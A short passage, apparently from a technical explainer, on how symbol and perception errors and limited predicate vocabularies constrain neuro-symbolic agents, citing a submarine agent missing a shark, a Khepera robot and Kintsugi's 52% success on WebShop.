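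When one model both chooses actions and answers questions, an error in its symbols affects both. The same thing happened when the kitchen robot's symbol "dirty" and its network shared one darkness signal. If ESBM's program for finding objects misses a shark, the submarine steers as if the shark weren't there, and the answerer can accurately report that no rule about sharks applied.

The vocabulary also limits what the agent can do, as it did for the Khepera robot that received only "blocked on the left" and "blocked on the right". A language model can propose new ESBM predicates during training, but only from information the system extracts from the game. Kintsugi had a similar difficulty with WebShop, a simulated online shop, where it bought a fully suitable product in only 52% of sessions. The product descriptions it received sometimes left out the detail that mattered, so no rule could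 act on it.
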